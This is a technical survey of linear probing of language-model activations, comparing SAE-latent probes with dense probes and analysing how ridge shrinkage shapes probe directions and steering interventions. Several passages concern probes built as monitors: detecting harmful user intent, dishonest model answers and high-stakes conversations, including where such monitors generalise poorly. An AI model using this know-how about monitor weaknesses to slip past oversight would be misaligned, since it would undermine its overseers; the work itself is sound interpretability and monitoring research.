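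The results with "pre-activations", the encoder's values before small ones become zero, support this reading. On a single token, a linear probe on pre-activations is equivalent to some dense probe on the original vector, because

$$w \cdot (W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) = (W_{\text{enc}}^{\top} w)\cdot x + \text{constant}$$

On the sentiment task, last-token probes on pre-activations were competitive with ordinary dense probes, as expected. When the probes used the maximum over tokens, pre-activations worked about as well as latents. Zeroing the small values therefore added little, and the benefit seems to come from the set of directions in which the maximum is taken.

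The study's raw-activation baselines read the last token or took the maximum of each coordinate, and taking the maximum helped little. Tillman and Mossing didn't include an attention-based probe, but they did try to bring information to the last token by appending a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, before probing the model's activations. Dense probes with this added question needed the fewest examples overall and matched the SAE probes when examples were plentiful, but they take more compute to run because the model has to process the extra text. When the researchers changed the language or format of the test conversations, SAE probes generalised worse than plain last-token probes in two of four cases, while probes with the added question never did.

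According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues probed every latent in the SAE, taking the maximum over tokens and converting each latent to 0 or 1. Their probes beat baselines that read only the last token. A probe on every latent is a pooled probe in a new basis, so its success would be evidence for using learned directions, not for selecting a few of them. Performance fell when Kantamneni and colleagues tried the conversion to 0 or 1 in their own multi-token test.

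### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well SAE probes recognise when a user of Gemma 2 9B wants something harmful, a task that matters for monitoring. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including harmless requests that looked harmful and harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways.

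Dense probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the best single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

To find out whether the problem lay in selecting too few latents, Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction, $\hat x$. Such a probe can use every latent, because

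$$w \cdot \hat x = \text{constant} + \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$$

These probes were also significantly worse than dense probes on the original activations when tested on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the relevant information before selection, so increasing $k$ could not have fully restored it. Bricken and colleagues found similar evidence in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat x$. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the prediction of a probe on this error closed the gap. A probe on the error alone did about as well as one on the latents.

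The DeepMind test was slightly biased against SAEs, because the researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. Without that cleaning, the dense probe might have learned those differences and generalised worse. After this project and similar results from other groups, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

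### Learning from a handful of positive examples

A monitor for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of normal examples and very few of the behaviour it has to detect. For this situation, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in the NeurIPS workshop paper *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared dense ridge probes with lasso probes on 1,024 SAE latents. They also tested attention-based probes and a method that compares each example with the class averages. They used two tasks, detecting spam with Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

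With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives worked better than using an equal number of each class. It raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam (1,750 negatives) and by 0.055 on dishonesty (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on dishonesty. The five best probes could be of any type, so these results are evidence that probes can learn from few positives, but not that latents are better for this.

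A limit of 1,024 latents also restricts the probe very little when there are so few positives. In the SAE for Gemma, about 408 of the 16,384 latents were active on a typical token. If there is one positive example and the probe reads one token, all of that example's active latents fit within the limit, with room for hundreds more. The ranking can't separate the latents that concern spam from those that concern the topic of that particular email. For Gemma, a wider SAE with fewer active latents did worse.

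When Tyagi and Heimersheim added spam written by another language model, probes on latents kept improving as the generated examples grew to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, while the benefit for dense probes tapered off. This may mean that latents are less sensitive to the repetitive style of generated text. But the main experiments used the same fixed penalty setting for ridge and lasso, which respond to it differently, so tuning the penalty for each could change the result.

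### Would a perfect dictionary do better?

SAE probes may underperform because current SAEs are imperfect, or because the properties themselves are not sparse in any natural set of features. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that SAE probes might underperform even with an ideal SAE that had one accurate latent for every feature in the model. A complex property may combine many basic features, and a probe limited to $k$ of them would miss part of it. The model may also have no feature for the property at the chosen layer, but a dense probe can still combine many weakly related features.

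This is the earlier case of many weak units, with latents in place of neurons. It is plausible for a task like deciding whether a headline was on the front page, and the smooth rise of AUROC with $k$ is consistent with it. Smith and colleagues also think Gemma may have no basic concept of harmful intent and the dense probe may detect a mixture of many concepts. Their reconstruction test shows that information loss is part of the problem but doesn't rule out this explanation for the rest.

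The commenter also objected to using one layer for all tasks, since a property might be sparse at a different layer. Another participant agreed that this could somewhat favour dense probes but doubted that it made a big difference. This is easy to test by letting each method choose its layer on validation data.

### Latents compared with neurons

These experiments mostly compare SAE probes with dense probes on the residual stream. They don't compare $k$ latents with $k$ selected MLP neurons, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

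Latents seem to be more specific than neurons for narrow properties. Kantamneni and colleagues took several of their datasets, including the compound words, from the earlier neuron study by Gurnee and colleagues. A single latent identified "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.999. Single neurons had also separated compounds almost perfectly, but they were far less specific. They were also less specific than transcoder features on two-word phrases.

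Other studies found no advantage for SAE latents over neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which latents were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts, and in the circuits of Arora and colleagues, latents were no more compact than neurons. Choosing latents is therefore reasonable when the aim is a specific detector for a narrow property, but there is little reason to expect a general gain in accuracy. A fair test would give both kinds of unit the same $k$, the same examples and the same selection rule.

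### Can a dense probe be read as easily?

A less accurate probe may still be useful if people can understand how it works. Bricken and colleagues trained small decision trees on latents. These were less accurate than logistic regression, but a simplified tree used only three latents, each with a clear meaning. Latents also helped them find a fault in their synthetic data. One latent that strongly predicted "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless prompts. Adding such formatting to harmful prompts misled both the latent-based probe and the dense probe.

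Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. The best latent responded mainly to full stops, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in one. They then ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and its scores were also highest on punctuation.

Both kinds of probe also exposed wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those disputed sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than the dense probe did, so it was less affected by wrong labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the undisputed ones.

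The examples that a dense probe scores highest mainly show its strongest pattern. They may not reveal an accidental pattern that is only the second or third most important, whereas an SAE probe lists its latents separately. SAE probes are also more convenient because public databases already describe many latents.

The descriptions can be wrong, though. The best latent for identifying places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In the living-room task, the latent with the seemingly least relevant description, which mentioned laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on French prompts.

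A researcher doesn't have to give up the dense probe's accuracy to benefit from the latents. Because the original activation is the reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat x + e$, any dense probe's score splits exactly into

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot e$$

Each term in the sum is one latent's contribution to the score, so researchers can list the largest contributions for any example. The last term is the part of the score that the latents don't account for. If it varies little between the classes, the latents explain most of how the probe separates them. For harmful intent, the reconstruction test suggests that this term may account for much of the separation, in which case even accurate descriptions of every latent would leave much of the probe's success unexplained.

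## How strongly should a pooled probe be shrunk, and does shrinkage find directions the model uses?

The weights of a pooled probe define a direction in activation space. The ridge penalty, $\lambda$, can affect this direction much more than it affects how well the probe predicts. Two probes fitted to the same data may both predict well even though their directions are almost perpendicular. The model's output may then change when the activations are moved along one direction but not the other.

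### What ridge does to loud and quiet directions

When units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ridge shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the probe's direction stays the same. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so ridge changes the probe's direction.

The effect is easiest to see in terms of principal components. These are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated in the data, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. A ridge probe makes the same predictions in any rotated coordinates, so we can fit it in these. Let $z_{ij}$ be the position of example $j$ along component $i$, and $f_j$ its target value, with the averages subtracted from both. With squared-error loss summed over $n$ examples, ridge minimises

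$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i z_{ij} - f_j\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

Because the components are uncorrelated, the terms that link different weights cancel, and we can find each weight on its own. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero and dividing by $n$ gives

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $c_i$ is the component's covariance with the target and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance.

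*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses this formula to explain how an unpenalized probe goes wrong. With $\lambda = 0$, the probe is ordinary least squares and the weight is $c_i/\sigma_i^2$. A component unrelated to the target still has some chance covariance with it, typically of size $\sigma_i\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by the variance gives a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_i\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks. Under ridge, the denominator can't fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight goes to zero as the variance does.

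Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the target has variance 1, and the activations have three components. The useful one has variance 4 and a real covariance of 0.6 with the target. A quiet component has variance 0.0001 and a loud one has variance 25,600. Neither is related to the target, but by chance their sample covariances with it will typically be about 0.00011 and 1.79. The table shows how the probe's squared weight is split between the components.

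| $\lambda/n$ | Useful component | Quiet component | Loud component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 15.1% | 0.0% | 84.9% |
| No upper limit | 10.1% | 0.0% | 89.9% |

Least squares puts almost all its squared weight on the quiet component. This barely affects its predictions, because a weight of 1.12 on a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves a typical prediction by only 0.011. A very heavy penalty makes the probe favor the loud component instead, because that component's chance covariance is larger than the useful component's real covariance. Between these extremes, the probe points almost entirely along the useful component across a 100,000-fold range of penalties.

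### From least squares to the difference of means

For a yes-or-no property with labels of 1 and 0, the covariance between the activations and the label is

$$c = \pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. As $\lambda$ grows, the differences between the variances in the denominators matter less and less, and the weights become proportional to $c$. An infinitely strong ridge penalty therefore gives the difference-of-means direction.

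With no penalty, least squares multiplies the difference in means by the inverse covariance matrix, which is Fisher's rule. Its more common name is linear discriminant analysis, or LDA. (LDA uses the covariance within the classes and least squares uses the total covariance, but this changes only the length of the weight vector.) All the ridge probes in between have the form

$$w \propto \left(\Sigma + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

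which is the penalized version of Fisher's rule that Dobriban and Wager analysed.

A ridge-penalized logistic probe also approaches the direction $c$ as the penalty grows. Under a very heavy penalty, all its weights are close to zero and every predicted probability is close to $\pi$. From there, the logistic loss falls fastest along $c$.

The best-known probe at the full-shrinkage end of the path is the "mass-mean" probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how language models represent true and false statements. Its direction is the difference between the class means. They concluded, partly from causal evidence, that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a difference of means can't inflate low-variance components. High-variance components can still distort it, though,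 so full shrinkage isn't always best.

### Tuning the penalty for prediction

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by its accuracy on validation data, if they tune it at all. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, did this separately for every model, layer and concept. They wanted directions for steering a model's behaviour. The probe therefore had to be accurate and cheap to fit, and its direction had to stay similar when the training data changed slightly. Their procedure has four steps:

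1. Rescale each coordinate of the residual stream to zero mean and unit variance, using only the training examples.
2. Fit 100 ridge-penalized logistic probes, with penalties that range over six orders of magnitude.
3. Keep the penalty with the best validation accuracy, or the heaviest of them if several tie.
4. Refit the probe on the training and validation examples together, and convert its weights back to the original scale.

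Some penalty is necessary when the training data are linearly separable, because scaling up the separating weights always reduces the logistic loss, so no finite solution is best. The RAPTOR study found separable data in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

The tests covered six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets, including film-review sentiment, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. In the table, stability is the average cosine similarity between directions refitted after dropping a random 20% of the examples. It is 1 if the direction never changes.

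| Method | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR (tuned ridge) | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Logistic probe, fixed light penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS (a distribution over directions) | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| xRFM (nonlinear) | 81.9% | 86.4% | 0.70 |

RAPTOR was faster to train than GCS and xRFM but slower than the two simplest methods, which don't search for a penalty.

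The fixed penalty is as strong as scikit-learn's default, so this comparison shows how much accuracy a researcher loses by not tuning it. The loss depends heavily on the task. With Llama-3.1-8B, tuning raised accuracy, averaged over layers, from 67.6% to 75.0% on hate speech, but only from 93.7% to 94.4% on a dataset about cities. These gains make it more plausible that weak penalties explain why full layers did worse than 500 random neurons in the hallucination studies.

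The difference-of-means result is less informative about the penalty. That probe used the raw activations, where a few outlier coordinates can dominate, and a decision threshold halfway between the class means. RAPTOR rescales the coordinates first, so under its heaviest penalties each weight, converted back to the original scale, is the difference in means divided by the coordinate's variance, as in the independence rule. Part of the seven-point gap in average accuracy may therefore come from the scaling or the threshold.

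The stability scores are also somewhat flattering, because any two refits share about 80% of their examples. More importantly, a stable direction can be wrong. The RAPTOR study includes a theoretical model in which the learned direction has a component of size $\alpha$ along the true direction and random error of size $\sigma$ at right angles to it. Two probes trained on separate samples then have a cosine similarity of about

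$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}$$

and accuracy depends on the same ratio, $\alpha/\sigma$. In this model, then, the penalty that gives the most accurate probe also gives the most stable one. But in the experiments, the most stable method was the least accurate. The model assumes independent coordinates with equal variance, whereas real activations have correlated noise. A difference-of-means probe ignores these correlations in the same way every time, which would make it consistent without making it accurate.

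RAPTOR's steering results provide little evidence about which penalty finds directions that the model uses. In the main test, the researchers calculated how far to move the activations to bring the probe's output probability to 0.9999 or 0.0001. The success rate was 100%, but calculating the shift this way practically guarantees that. They also had a language model rate text about films for the strength of the intended sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the 160 of 300 cases where all the outputs were valid, the average was 2.88 with RAPTOR, 2.14 with GCS and 1.74 without steering. This is some evidence of a real effect, but it covers only one concept and doesn't compare penalties.

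### When the penalty hardly matters

The penalty made almost no difference to the conclusions of *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The study examined TabPFNv2, a model that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones. The researchers trained ridge-penalized logistic probes at each layer to find where the classes become linearly readable. With the standard penalty, average accuracy over 45 datasets rose from 0.480 at layer 8 to 0.771 at layer 9.

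They then refitted the probes with five penalties spanning four orders of magnitude. The jump between the two layers ranged only from 0.291 to 0.321, so it is a property of the model and not of the probe's settings. The heaviest penalty gave the highest accuracy at the input and at every layer except the last, which suggests that the standard penalty was slightly too light.

TabPFNv2's vectors have only 192 coordinates, compared with thousands in a language model, so a probe is less likely to overfit. The check also measured only accuracy. As the example with three components shows, predictions can stay nearly the same while the direction changes completely, so a researcher who plans to interpret the direction or steer along it would also need to compare the directions.

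### Shrinkage without an explicit penalty

Training shrinks some probes' weights even though their loss has no ridge term. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses AdamW to train probes that flag high-stakes conversations from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B. AdamW can apply weight decay, which reduces every weight by a small fraction at each step. The total shrinkage depends on the decay setting, the step size and the length of training.

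Stopping early also limits the weights. Suppose plain gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and takes $t$ steps of size $\eta$ on a squared-error loss. The weight along component $i$ is then

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sigma_i^2}\left(1 - (1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^t\right)$$

For a very quiet component, this is approximately $\eta t\,c_i$, the same as with a ridge penalty of $\lambda/n = 1/(\eta t)$. Gradient descent learns the loud components first, so a short training run suppresses the quiet ones much as ridge does. AdamW also rescales the step for each weight, so the match is only approximate for the monitoring probes. Even so, a paper's training schedule can matter as much as its stated penalty, and a probe with no stated penalty isn't necessarily equivalent to least squares.

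### Testing the directions by intervention

Emneby and colleagues directly tested whether shrinkage finds directions that a model uses. They fitted least-squares and ridge probes to the same activations and intervened along each probe's direction. They compared the results with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent on the outcomes of interventions. DAS is not trained to predict the property from the activations, so it provides an independent reference for the direction the model uses.

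Their first test used a small transformer with four layers and 64 coordinates, trained to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose three states are not shown to the transformer. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the transformer has to track the probability of each state given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief. The correct belief and the correct prediction for any belief are known exactly, so the researchers could shift the activations towards a chosen belief and check whether the output changed as it should.

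Their second test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. The probes predicted the birth year from the residual stream at layer 8, on the last token of the name. To test a direction $v$ (a vector of length 1), the researchers took a base person and a source person and replaced the base's activation along $v$ with the source's:

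$$\tilde a = a_{\text{base}} + \bigl(v\cdot a_{\text{source}} - v\cdot a_{\text{base}}\bigr)\,v$$

If the model uses $v$ to represent birth years, its answer should move towards the source's decade.

Both errors in the table are mean squared errors. The probe error is calculated with birth years scaled to variance 1, and the intervention error for Llama is in squared decades.

| Model | Direction | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
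|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

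On Llama, least squares had by far the lowest probe error, but its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge roughly halved the intervention error and came close to DAS. Among these methods, the lower the probe error, the higher the intervention error was.

The angles are the most convincing part of the result. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle, so 26° is a very close match. The researchers fitted about a dozen ridge probes solely to predict birth years, and used interventions only to choose among them. Choosing from so few candidates couldn't have produced a match this close unless the ridge path already passed near the direction the model uses.

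The formula explains why the least-squares probes failed. In the toy transformer, a single component held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, and its variance of about $10^{-18}$ may be little more than rounding error. On Llama, the weight was spread over many low-variance components, and changing these one at a time barely affected the answer. A combination of them might still have had an effect, but a DAS search over the 100 components with the largest weights found none that did.

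These interventions moved the activations only by amounts that occur naturally. A typical swap moved them more than 13 times as far along the ridge direction as along the least-squares direction, because the activations vary little along the latter. A larger push along the least-squares direction might have changed the output, but it would have created activations the model never produces by itself, and wouldn't have shown that the model normally uses the direction.

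### Why held-out accuracy exposed only one of the failures

Emneby and colleagues fitted most of their probes without holding out any data, but they also tested the effect of doing so. On Llama, the least-squares probe had an error of 0.05 on the 80% of people used for training and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28, so a researcher who looked at held-out data would have preferred ridge.

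This is ordinary overfitting. With 6,400 training examples and 4,096 coordinates, standard theory for least squares predicts that the held-out error should be about

$$\frac{1}{(1 - 4{,}096/6{,}400)^2} = 7.7$$

times the training error. The observed ratio was about 7.6. The weights on the quiet components came mostly from chance covariances, which don't recur in new data. When the researchers measured each component's covariance with birth year on half of the prompts, 3,976 of the 4,096 were within three standard errors of zero.

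In the toy transformer, the least-squares probe's error on held-out sequences was still about a tenth of ridge's (0.0004 compared with 0.005), and the probe still had almost no effect on the output. The main dataset contains every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so its covariances have no sampling error. The quiet components must therefore carry faint but real traces of the belief, which recur in new sequences but which the model doesn't use. Testing on held-out data can rule out patterns that arose by chance, but it can't show whether the model uses the patterns that remain.

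The best penalty for prediction may not be the best for intervention, and on Llama they probably differed. The selected ridge probe had almost the same error on training and held-out data, which usually means that a lighter penalty would predict better. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one with the best intervention results. This requires knowing what the model should output after each intervention, which is easy for birth years but much less clear when the intervention reduces a "hallucination" signal.

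### Why too much shrinkage also hurts

As the penalty increased, the intervention error in both models fell to a minimum and then rose. On Llama, the angle to DAS followed the same pattern.

Emneby and colleagues point out that even an infinite penalty gives no weight to a loud component that has no covariance with the target, so it doesn't simply select the loudest direction. This is true of the exact covariance, but in a finite sample a component also covaries with the target by chance, in proportion to its standard deviation. The loudest component in the Llama data had a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 examples, its chance covariance with birth year would typically be about 1.8, as in the example with three components. Under a heavy enough penalty, such components can pull the probe away from the useful ones. Loud components may also have real covariance with the target that the model doesn't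 use, for example because different kinds of people were born in different decades.

The best ridge direction on Llama avoided this problem. The variance along it was 3.8, about 6,700 times smaller than that of the highest-variance component. Its penalty corresponds to $\lambda/n = 1.25$, which is far below the variance of that component and far above that of the low-variance ones.

### How far the result carries over

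The experiments give good evidence that some shrinkage is better than none for finding a direction that the model uses. But they cover only one language model and one property, and even the best directions gave only partial control. On Llama, a mean squared error of 7.1 means a typical miss of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention. The theory applies to continuous targets and squared-error loss, whereas most probes predict a yes-or-no label with logistic loss.

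The experiments also don't include a lasso or any other sparse probe. A lasso penalty limits the size of the weights too, so it might have avoided the quiet components just as well. The result supports shrinkage, but it doesn't show that ridge is better than the lasso or that every well-shrunk probe finds a usable direction. In the medical hallucination study, steering along the difference between class means was no more reliable than steering with selected neurons, even though a ridge probe approaches that direction under heavy shrinkage.

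### Weights are not a map of the signal

Neuroscientists had encountered a related problem when they used linear classifiers to decode brain activity and mapped the weights. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study that applies their method, illustrates this with two measurements. The first is the target minus some noise, and the second is just that noise. Adding them predicts the target perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the target.

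This is correct behavior, because the decoder uses the second measurement to cancel the noise in the first, as in the earlier example of two neurons that share noise. Fisher's rule gives those neurons weights of 5.2 and −4.8, although only the first neuron's average differs between the classes. Anyone who ranked the neurons by the size of their weights would conclude that both encode the property about equally strongly.

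Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction that multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it to convert decoder weights into "activation patterns". For a single probe, the pattern is

$$A \propto \Sigma\,w$$

which is the covariance of each unit with the probe's score. In the example with two neurons, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), so it correctly shows no signal in the second neuron.

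Applying the correction to a least-squares probe, which has weights $\Sigma^{-1}c$, gives the pattern $\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}c = c$. Ridge approaches this same direction as its penalty goes to infinity. For a yes-or-no property, the direction is the difference of means, so a researcher can see where the signal lies by comparing each unit's average activation between the two classes, whatever probe they use for prediction.

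The pattern still doesn't show whether the model uses the signal, and it may not be the best direction for steering. For the birth-year probe, the corrected least-squares direction would lie at the far end of the ridge path, past the point where heavier penalties began to make the interventions worse. Emneby and colleagues didn't test this direction, but doing so would require only one matrix multiplication and a repeat of the same interventions.
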